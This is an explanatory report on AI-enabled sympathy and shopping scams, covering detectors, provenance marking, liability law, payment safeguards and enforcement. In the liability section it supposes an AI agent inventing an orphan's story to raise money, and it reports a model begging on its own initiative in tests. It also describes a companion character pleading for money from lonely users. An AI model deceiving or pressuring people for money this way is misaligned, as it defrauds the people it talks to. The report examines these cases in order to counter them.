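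Detecting a scam may be easier than predicting when the request for money will come. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned victims' reports to the Better Business Bureau into 11,573 structured conversations and tested whether models could predict if the scammer's next turn would be the final attempt to extract something. Smaller models trained for the task did much better than general chatbots, which struggled to follow how the risk grew. The data came from victims' recollections, not full chat logs, so even the better models might do worse on a live conversation. A messaging app may therefore have to show a warning when the request arrives instead of just before it.

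### Warnings on the phone

A detector that runs on the phone can check a conversation without sending it to a company. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a feature that listens to suspicious calls and warns the user if the caller's speech resembles a known fraud. A related feature checks text messages, and on some newer phones it also looks for the gradual patterns of romance-baiting. Google gives the example of a customer who hung up on a fake bank after a call warning, but one case doesn't show how often the warnings work. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the feature can't detect every scam call.

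WhatsApp began testing a similar warning in August 2026. According to Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026), WhatsApp checks messages from people outside the user's contacts and shows a banner that the sender can't see. The user can block or report the sender, continue the chat, or mark it as trusted, which stops further warnings. Help Net Security's *Meta turns to AI to sniff out scams* reports that Messenger instead asks users whether they want to share recent messages for an AI review.

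These designs protect privacy but leave the most attached victims exposed. WhatsApp's warning is optional, and Google's call feature is off by default and never checks calls with saved contacts. Someone who has talked to a supposed romantic partner for three weeks has probably saved the number, and might mark the chat as trusted if a warning did appear. These features don't help Leo's user either, because Leo isn't a stranger on a messaging app.

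Blocking messages automatically would protect people who ignore warnings, but it would also cut off honest callers. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), a paper on detecting phone scams from speech, recommends using its predictions to trigger a review instead of an automatic block.

### How many honest appeals would a detector flag?

When scams are rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. Adnan and colleagues report that their system caught 98.4% of scams and wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations. It also wrongly flagged 6.6% of 76 honest conversations that they had written to start like scams, such as a real relative asking for help. The 6.6% rate is probably a better guide to how often the system would flag honest appeals for money.

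Suppose a platform checks a million conversations and 1 in 1,000 is a fraud. The detector catches 984 of the 1,000 frauds. At the lower error rate it also flags 2.7% of the 999,000 honest conversations, which is 26,973, or about 27 for each fraud it catches. At the higher rate it flags 67. The ratio depends heavily on how common fraud is:

| Share of conversations that are frauds | Frauds caught | Honest conversations flagged for each fraud caught, at 2.7% | The same, at 6.6% |
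|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 984 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,840 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 98,400 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The shares of fraud are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for sympathy appeals. The error rates are also uncertain. The 2.7% comes from four mistakes in 150 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.0% to 6.7%, which would give between 10 and 68 false alarms per fraud in the first row. To reach one false alarm per fraud in that row, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest conversations, and confirming that rate would take thousands of honest examples.

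A platform can improve the ratio by checking only conversations where fraud is more common, such as those in which a new account asks a stranger for cryptocurrency. It should also match its response to the error rate. A banner that is wrong 27 times for every fraud it flags is a nuisance, and users may learn to ignore it. Freezing 27 honest fundraisers to stop one fraud like Mira's would be much worse, because some of them would be raising money for real operations.

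### Marks in pictures, sound and text

Provenance marking records that AI made or altered a piece of content, but it doesn't show whether an appeal is honest. The two main methods are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information attached to a file. Under C2PA, the best-known standard, it includes a signed history of the tools that made and edited the file. The signature reveals tampering with the history, but anyone can delete the whole record. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people don't notice but the right software can find. Text can carry a watermark in its choice of words, though a short message has too few words to show it reliably, and rewriting can remove it.

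Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Seyfarth Shaw, *European Commission Press Release*, 2026). The duty covers text, images, sound and video, with exceptions for source code and light editing such as grammar correction. Open-source systems are not automatically exempt. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

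California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden mark that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool to detect the marks. A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026. From 2027 it also requires large platforms to check posts for provenance data and show it to users, so that donors can see information that would otherwise stay hidden.

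Even if a provider marks Mira's photograph properly, the mark may not reach the donor:

| What the operator does | Metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the original file | Present, if the platform keeps it | Present |
| Posts a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Crops, shrinks and compresses the picture heavily | Usually lost | May become unreadable |
| Has another AI model redraw it | Lost | Often lost |
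| Uses a model that adds no marks | Never there | Never there |

Platforms routinely compress pictures, and many remove metadata as they do so, which can destroy a mark even if no one attacks it deliberately. Seyfarth Shaw advises companies to test whether their marks survive compression and format changes.

A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a photograph is real, and people can't reliably tell by looking closely. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis in which people correctly judged whether something was a deepfake about 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He also expects fraudsters to forge provenance marks as more people rely on them.

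A mark that survives still doesn't reveal fraud, because an honest charity's picture would carry the same mark as one from Mira's operator if the charity generated a face to protect a patient. The marks may be more useful to investigators. They can't find an original photograph of an invented child, but they could use a surviving mark to learn which company's system made the picture, and that company may have records of who asked for it.

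### Who is asking?

Platforms can check the identity documents of advertisers and fundraisers before they can reach the public. Help Net Security reports that Meta is expanding such checks for advertisers. These checks discourage casual fraud, but criminals can buy identities. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam compounds often set up profiles with IDs that cost $70 to $100. Meta (2026) acknowledges that fraudsters may not immediately use new accounts maliciously, so platforms have to keep checking after approval.

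Reviewers can also approve something that later changes. The dating-app studio wrote code that hid parts of its apps while Apple and Google were reviewing them. During a review, it could also turn off the feature that sent users to outside payment companies.

Henrik's company would pass an identity check because it is a registered business. The check would help buyers only if the platform showed them the result. A line under the advert giving the trading company's name and country would contradict the story of an old man in his workshop. American and EU laws require online marketplaces to verify many of their sellers, but Henrik's company sells from its own website.

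AI agents could carry identifiers too. An agent would attach a signed code to its messages or payment requests, and the recipient's software would use the code to look up who is responsible for the agent. Visa and Mastercard have developed identifiers for agents that shop on a customer's behalf, so that shops can tell them from malicious bots. Similar identifiers for agents that ask for money could let a donor confirm that Grace's messages come from the clinic. A swindler would leave the code out, so a missing code would be a useful warning only once most honest agents had one. Even a valid code would only show who runs the agent and wouldn't confirm that its story is true.

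### Before the money leaves

A bank can compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. British banks introduced these checks in 2020, and euro-area banks have had to offer them since October 2025. If Mira's aunt asked a donor to transfer money to "the children's hospital" and the account belonged to a private individual, the bank would report a mismatch before the donor paid. The aunt could avoid the mismatch by giving the real account name and saying that a cousin is collecting for the family. The check doesn't cover cryptocurrency, and it wouldn't flag payments to Henrik's company, whose account is in its own name.

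A delay gives the payer time to think and the bank time to investigate. Since 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Delays counter artificial deadlines, one of the most common tactics in these scams. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had banned Cambodian scammers who urged people to act before imaginary bonuses expired and told them to keep the conversations secret. Secrecy is harder to counter, because a person who has promised not to tell anyone may also lie to the bank about what the payment is for.

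Warnings and delays work best when the payer can check the story with someone outside the conversation. Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will start answering these checks themselves with cloned voices, so the bank should tell customers to look up a hospital's number, for example, rather than use one from the chat. Even this may not be enough for someone who won't believe that her sweetheart is invented. Singapore goes further and lets the police temporarily restrict a person's bank account if they reasonably believe she is about to send money to a scammer. This may protect her money, but it also lets officials overrule an adult's decision about how to use it.

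Strict controls make more sense for large transfers than for small gifts. Mira's donors gave $50 each on average, and a bank that investigated every $50 payment to a stranger would delay many honest ones. The crowdfunding site is better placed to act, because it can protect everyone who donates through it with one check, by holding the donations until the hospital confirms that it has a patient called Mira.

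Payment checks do little to stop Leo, because the bouquets are cheap and the company is who it says it is. If the user is 15, an app store could require a parent to approve each purchase. For an adult, the better control is inside the app, where the company could block any reply that both complains of loneliness and mentions a price. This is technically easy, but the company would have to do it, and it makes money from these replies.

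## Who can be made to stop the operation or repay the victim?

A company that profits from an AI character's pleas for money has little reason to block them, so an outsider may have to force it to. In the worst cases, the operator is the hardest party to find. Victims and regulators then turn to the businesses that supplied the software, showed the advert or moved the money. These businesses are easy to find and can afford to pay, but they are less to blame, and the law often protects them.

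### If the agent made up the lie, who lied?

The man behind Mira, the invented orphan, knew from the start that she didn't exist. Suppose he had instead given his agent a bank account and told it only to raise as much money as it could, and the agent had made up the story of the earthquake, the operation and the aunt by itself. Nobody could sue or prosecute the agent, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. Fraud requires a person who knew the story was false, and on the first day no person would have known that.

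That changes when he reads the posts. He checks on the agent once a week, so by the second week he knows that it is collecting for a child he has never heard of, and keeping the money after that is good evidence of intent. If he avoids looking, prosecutors can argue that he was wilfully blind. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Carelessness isn't enough, so the first week's donations would be the hardest to include in a fraud charge.

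Consumer law mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't require intent. The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's statement counts as the company's own is a Canadian one, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could claim the reduction after his trip. Another page of the website contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website (Sookman, 2024).

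The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot reportedly wasn't built with AI. Moffatt also had to show negligence. Sookman notes that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot, and he expects later defendants to try this. That defence wouldn't help Henrik's company against the FTC, because a seller can deceive people even when it has taken care.

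Older cases support the tribunal's conclusion, but their reasoning doesn't fit AI agents well. In 1972 an American court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed, reasoning that a computer acts only on the information and directions its programmers give it. An AI agent can say things nobody programmed it to say, such as that Henrik finished a customer's bag the night before hand surgery. A better reason for holding the company responsible is that it chose to use software to deal with customers on its behalf and kept the money it received as a result.

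Two states have put the principle into statute. Utah's rule that a company can't blame the AI for an unlawful statement applies to every law that the Utah Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Those laws include the state's Charitable Solicitations Act, so the rule covers donations as well as sales. The clinic whose agent writes as Grace couldn't answer a complaint under that act by blaming its software. But the rule removes only that defense, so if a statute requires knowledge, the state must still prove that a person had it.

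Utah's criminal code has a similar provision, *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), under which a person may be guilty if he "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" an AI to commit an offence. If "intentionally" applies to both verbs, an operator who asked the agent only to get money might not be guilty. If it applies only to "prompts", he could be guilty because he set the agent running, though prosecutors would probably still have to prove the state of mind that the offence itself requires.

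Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies only to civil cases, and defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. Mira's operator might argue that he never expected his agent to invent an orphan. But GPT-4.5 begged on its own initiative in OpenAI's tests in early 2025, so someone who gives an agent a money target and no rule against lying would struggle to argue that a hard-luck story was unforeseeable.

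Proving that a company broke the law doesn't always get customers their money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC can't obtain refunds through its usual power to seek injunctions. Unless the company broke a specific rule, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The claim that Henrik sewed the bags would easily meet that standard, but a lie that the agent made up and nobody at the company read might not. State attorneys general and customers can instead use state laws, many of which allow refunds more readily.

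### What agents did when they raised real money

The best-documented example of agents raising money with little supervision is the AI Village experiment. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes how four agents, each with its own computer, worked for about two hours a day for 30 days in 2025. They chose a charity, Helen Keller International, and set up a donation page and a Twitter account. They raised $1,481 for that charity and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The donation page for the Malaria Consortium, Agent Village's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, stated that AI agents were running the appeal.

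In 2026 the agents held another appeal, for Doctors Without Borders, and this one did include a false claim. One agent, gemini-3-1-pro, urged readers to help beat the previous year's total, which it believed was $232. In its correction, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, the agent gave the real total as about $1,984 and explained that it had seen only the figure on one agent's page. A donor who wanted to help set a record might call the mistake material. But nobody had lied in the sense that fraud law requires, and the money was for the charity either way.

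The agent corrected the claim after someone pointed it out. Mira's donors can't point out a false claim, because they don't know what is false, and her operator wouldn't want it corrected. According to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the village's organisers also restricted unsolicited messages to people, which a swindler wouldn't do. This may help explain why AI Village's page shows only $505 towards a goal of $5,000. The sums are weak evidence of how persuasive the agents were, especially as people were following the experiment for its own sake. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a commentary on the first season, raises the question of how much people gave for other reasons, "such as pity".

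### Can the toolmaker be liable?

The FTC has tried once to hold the maker of an AI writing tool responsible for lies its customers might tell. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce 43 kinds of text, including, from April 2021, reviews and testimonials. A subscriber typed a few keywords, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the drafts often included details that would deceive shoppers and almost certainly be untrue of the person posting them. Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 drafts.

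The FTC alleged that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the service was itself an unfair practice. Rytr settled without admitting liability. The order banned it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews, and was to last 20 years. The FTC approved the order 3–2 in December 2024.

Consumer Reports (2024), an American consumer organisation, had urged the FTC to approve the order. It argued that companies have a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse of their products, and cited the FTC's successful case against Qchex, a service that let customers create cheques on any bank account without verifying that it was theirs. Under this duty, a company would have to take precautions that prevent more harm than they cost, and more of them if its product's design made abuse likely, but it wouldn't have to pay for every fraud committed with the product.

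A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review past orders that might hold back AI, and Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the Rytr order, was now chairman.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception when it gives them deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr showed none of these. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review, and the tool had an honest use because a customer could edit a draft to describe her own experience. Ferguson had argued in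 his dissent that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters.

Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter in 2024, thought that even an inaccurate draft could be useful. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might read a generated line about shedding, realise that her own dog was shedding more, and add this to her review. In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the law firm Kelley Drye thought the case was new because it made a company liable for what others might do with its product, not because it involved AI.

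The missing evidence is the strongest argument for cancelling the order. With customers producing thousands of reviews each, the FTC should have been able to find one that misled somebody. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil maker can't see that one customer has written 10,000 reviews. Holyoak's argument also assumes that a person reads the draft before anyone else does. An AI agent sends its messages straight to the customer, so nobody can correct them first. No court has decided who was right, because Rytr consented both to the order and to its removal.

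The 2025 reasoning still allows a case against whoever supplied Henrik's agent. A firm that sells a general customer-service agent isn't liable just because some buyers will misuse it. It would be more likely to face liability if it kept serving Henrik's company after customers complained that Henrik was invented. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, cites *Waltham Watch* (1963) as an example of such liability. The owner of a watch trademark knew from complaints that its licensees were misleading buyers about who had made the watches and where, and a court upheld the FTC's order against it. Mufarrige heads the FTC's consumer-protection bureau and supports cancelling the Rytr order, so the agency's critics aren't the only people who would favour this reading.

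This approach can discourage developers from monitoring conversations for fraud, because what they learn may make them liable, and a developer that never looks can say it had no reason to know. A duty to take reasonable precautions, as Consumer Reports proposes, would remove the advantage of not looking, but courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, won't help these victims recover their money, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for payments they were deceived into making.

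### The platform that carried the advert

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post. Courts have generally applied this to paid adverts as well as ordinary posts. The social network that sold advertising to Henrik's company would therefore not be liable merely for being paid to show people his farewell letter.

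Section 230 doesn't protect a platform from federal criminal charges or from claims that it broke its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), two people who had lost money through adverts on Facebook sued Meta. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim, but let them argue that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to act against harmful adverts. A platform can weaken this kind of claim by promising less in its terms.

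A platform may also lose its protection if it helps to create the illegal content. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over investment adverts that used his likeness without permission. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because it was unclear whether Meta's advertising tools had only carried the adverts or had contributed to what made them unlawful. This question will matter more as platforms offer to generate adverts. If a platform's software generated the picture of Henrik's workshop or wrote his letter, the platform would find it harder to argue that someone else provided that information.

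A platform that faces little risk of being sued has mixed incentives to remove scam adverts. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal documents showed Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue to come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta reportedly banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected fraudsters who fell below that threshold. Meta said that the 10% estimate was rough and too high. Higher prices may discourage some fraudsters, but they also give the platform a larger share of what the others steal.

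ICPEN's *Consumers warned about 'ghost stores' imitating Australian businesses* reports that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission wrote to Meta and to Shopify, whose software runs many ghost stores, asking both companies to scrutinise the stores and take "appropriate action". The letters could be effective because closing an advertising account or web shop stops sales at once, wherever the owner lives. But the letters don't oblige either company to act, and ghost stores often reopen under new names.

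Australia has since strengthened its powers with the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025, which lets the government require chosen industries to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government chose banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms first, and is phasing in their duties. The largest fines exceed A$50 million. The Act may cover a ghost store that sends real clothes, because its broad definition of a scam focuses on whether someone deceived the consumer and caused a loss.

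Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but must act quickly once it does. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. "I think Mira is fake" probably wouldn't be enough, but a letter from the hospital saying it has no such patient would be. The Act also requires platforms to show who paid for an advert, so Henrik's adverts would have to name the trading company. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content, and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

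### Reversing a card payment

For most buyers, the quickest remedy is a chargeback. The buyer's bank takes the payment back from the seller's bank, usually because the goods never came, were faulty, or weren't as described. The seller can contest it, so the buyer needs evidence. Henrik's customer could send her bank the listing that says he sewed every bag by hand and a picture of the same bag from a factory's website.

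Consumer NZ's *How to get your money back from 'ghost stores'* (2026) recommends asking the bank for a chargeback instead of paying to return goods to a ghost store. It describes a woman called Anna, who paid NZ$124 for two dresses from a shop called Elyse Auckland. The shop advertised them as premium cotton, but they felt like a tent. It offered her discounts on other clothes before it agreed to a refund and gave her a return address in China. She spent NZ$66 on postage, but the recipient refused the parcel and the dresses came back to her. She had lost NZ$190 in total.

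Chargebacks can also help stop the operation, because card networks penalise businesses that get too many and may cut them off. But satisfied customers rarely complain, so a shop whose bags are tolerable may stay below the limit for years. Donors have difficulty using chargebacks because the rules are mainly about purchases, and Mira's donors weren't expecting to receive anything. Cryptocurrency payments have no chargeback.

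Some countries add legal rights to the card networks' rules. In Britain, a credit-card company shares the seller's liability for goods costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Henrik's $89 bag would fall below the minimum. American law lets credit-card holders dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but they must normally write to the card company within 60 days of getting the bill. A shop that keeps a customer waiting for a refund can use up much of that time.

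### The companies that process payments

A shop usually needs a payment company to connect it to the card networks, and the FTC can sue that company if it helps fraudsters take money. Mufarrige cites Paddle, which agreed in June 2025 to pay $5 million to settle allegations that it had processed payments unfairly and helped deceptive tech-support schemes. In January 2026 the FTC asked a court to hold other processors in contempt, alleging that they had systematically violated a 2015 order.

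The FTC set the Rytr order aside because nobody had shown that its customers' reviews did any harm. A payment processor would find this defence harder to use, since it handles the money and sees the complaints. High chargeback rates are a warning sign, as is a merchant spreading its sales over several accounts to keep each account's rate down. The Telemarketing Sales Rule also bans giving substantial help to a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that he is breaking certain parts of the rule. But Henrik's shop sells through a website, so the FTC would probably have to rely on the general ban on unfair practices instead.

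If victims sue payment processors, the processors may respond by refusing honest businesses that are small or unusual, including a real leatherworker who suddenly sells a lot of stock because he is retiring. But when the seller is abroad and keeps changing its name, the processor may be the only company in the chain that a domestic court can reach.

### When the victim sent a bank transfer

Banks have long had to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, such as those made with a stolen password. Mira's donors and the victims of romance-baiting authorised their payments because someone lied to them, and countries treat these losses very differently:

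| Place | When a bank must refund a customer who paid because of a lie | Maximum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Most domestic transfers to a fraudster, unless the customer was grossly negligent | £85,000 per claim | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | Mainly when the fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, or the bank lacked required fraud controls | The full loss | Agreed in November 2025 but not yet applicable |
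| Australia | When the bank broke its duties under the new scams law | No fixed sum | Duties being phased in |
| United States | No general duty | – | – |

The British scheme is the most generous. The sender's bank normally has to refund the customer within five business days, and the bank that received the money reimburses it for half. This gives receiving banks a reason to look for fraudsters' accounts, which they otherwise have little incentive to do. The scheme doesn't cover cards, cryptocurrency or payments abroad, and banks can deduct up to £100 from each claim unless the customer was vulnerable. Someone in Britain who transferred the equivalent of $50 to Mira's aunt might therefore receive nothing, even with a valid claim.

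The EU's planned rules would help even fewer victims of sympathy scams, because most of the scammers pose as orphans, sweethearts or shopkeepers, not banks. The part of the rules aimed at platforms may matter more. A bank that refunded a victim could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. A bank can afford a lawsuit that a donor who lost $50 can't, so this could put more pressure on platforms than letting each victim sue.

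A ghost store that ships something may fall outside these schemes. The British rules exclude private disputes about goods, such as an order from a real seller that arrives late or broken. Henrik's company is registered, and its customers have received their bags. The customers could reply that the exclusion doesn't cover dishonesty, and that the company lied from the beginning about who made the bags. But a bank employee has to decide within days, and will find it harder to tell that a life story is false than that a parcel is empty.

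Australian shoppers face the same obstacle. Wong's *Misleading 'ghost stores' haunting Australian consumers* quotes Stephen Nowicki, legal director of the Consumer Action Law Centre, who says such cases are harder than an outright scam because it isn't obvious which discounts are genuine. He says there is "very little you can do" against a shop based overseas. Sending a cheap product thus protects the operator and pleases some customers. Because Henrik's company sends a bag, which it buys for $11, it can describe a fraud complaint as a disagreement about quality.

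### When the operator is abroad

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million by relying on authority rather than sympathy. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the men are accused of using AI to imitate the voices and images of company executives and outside lawyers, and persuading employees to send money for confidential deals that didn't exist. The alleged victims include hospitals, a bank and a pet-food company.

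Police arrested one man in Spain in June, another in Spain in August and the third in Britain in September. Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that requests to extradite them to the United States were still pending in November. According to the indictment, the scheme ended in February, four to seven months before the arrests. By then the money had passed through accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China and into cryptocurrency. Neither report mentions any of it being returned.

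Prosecutors had advantages in this case that they would lack against Mira's operator. The victims were companies that knew they had lost money and had records of where they sent it. The smallest of the six losses that ABC News lists was almost $2.7 million, about 67 times what all of Mira's donors gave combined. The suspects were also in countries that regularly extradite people to the United States. A court in a country without an extradition treaty may be unable to send a suspect to the United States, and many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens.

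Prosecutors can pursue frauds that exploit affection if the losses are large enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* describes a group accused of stealing more than $100 million through romance scams and fake business emails. Ghana extradited three of the four accused to New York in August 2025, while the fourth remained at large. Mira's $40,000 loss would hardly justify that effort by itself, though investigators might find that the same man had operated twenty other orphan personas.

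Arrests can also catch the wrong people, because many of the junior workers in romance-baiting are victims of trafficking. A raid on a compound may rescue them, but prosecutors who charge whoever typed the messages would punish victims and leave the owners free. As software does more of the typing, there will be fewer such workers to arrest or to question about their employers.

Consumer agencies have an easier option, which is to take the shop offline. In the EU, national authorities can order the removal of online content or the deletion of a web address if nothing else will stop serious harm to consumers. They can also ask authorities in other member states to act. The FTC can share evidence with foreign agencies under the US SAFE WEB Act, which expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. These powers may close Henrik's shop within weeks, before more customers pay. They do little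 for customers who have already paid, because anyone who wins a refund in an American court must still persuade a court in the company's own country to enforce it, which would not be worth doing for $89.
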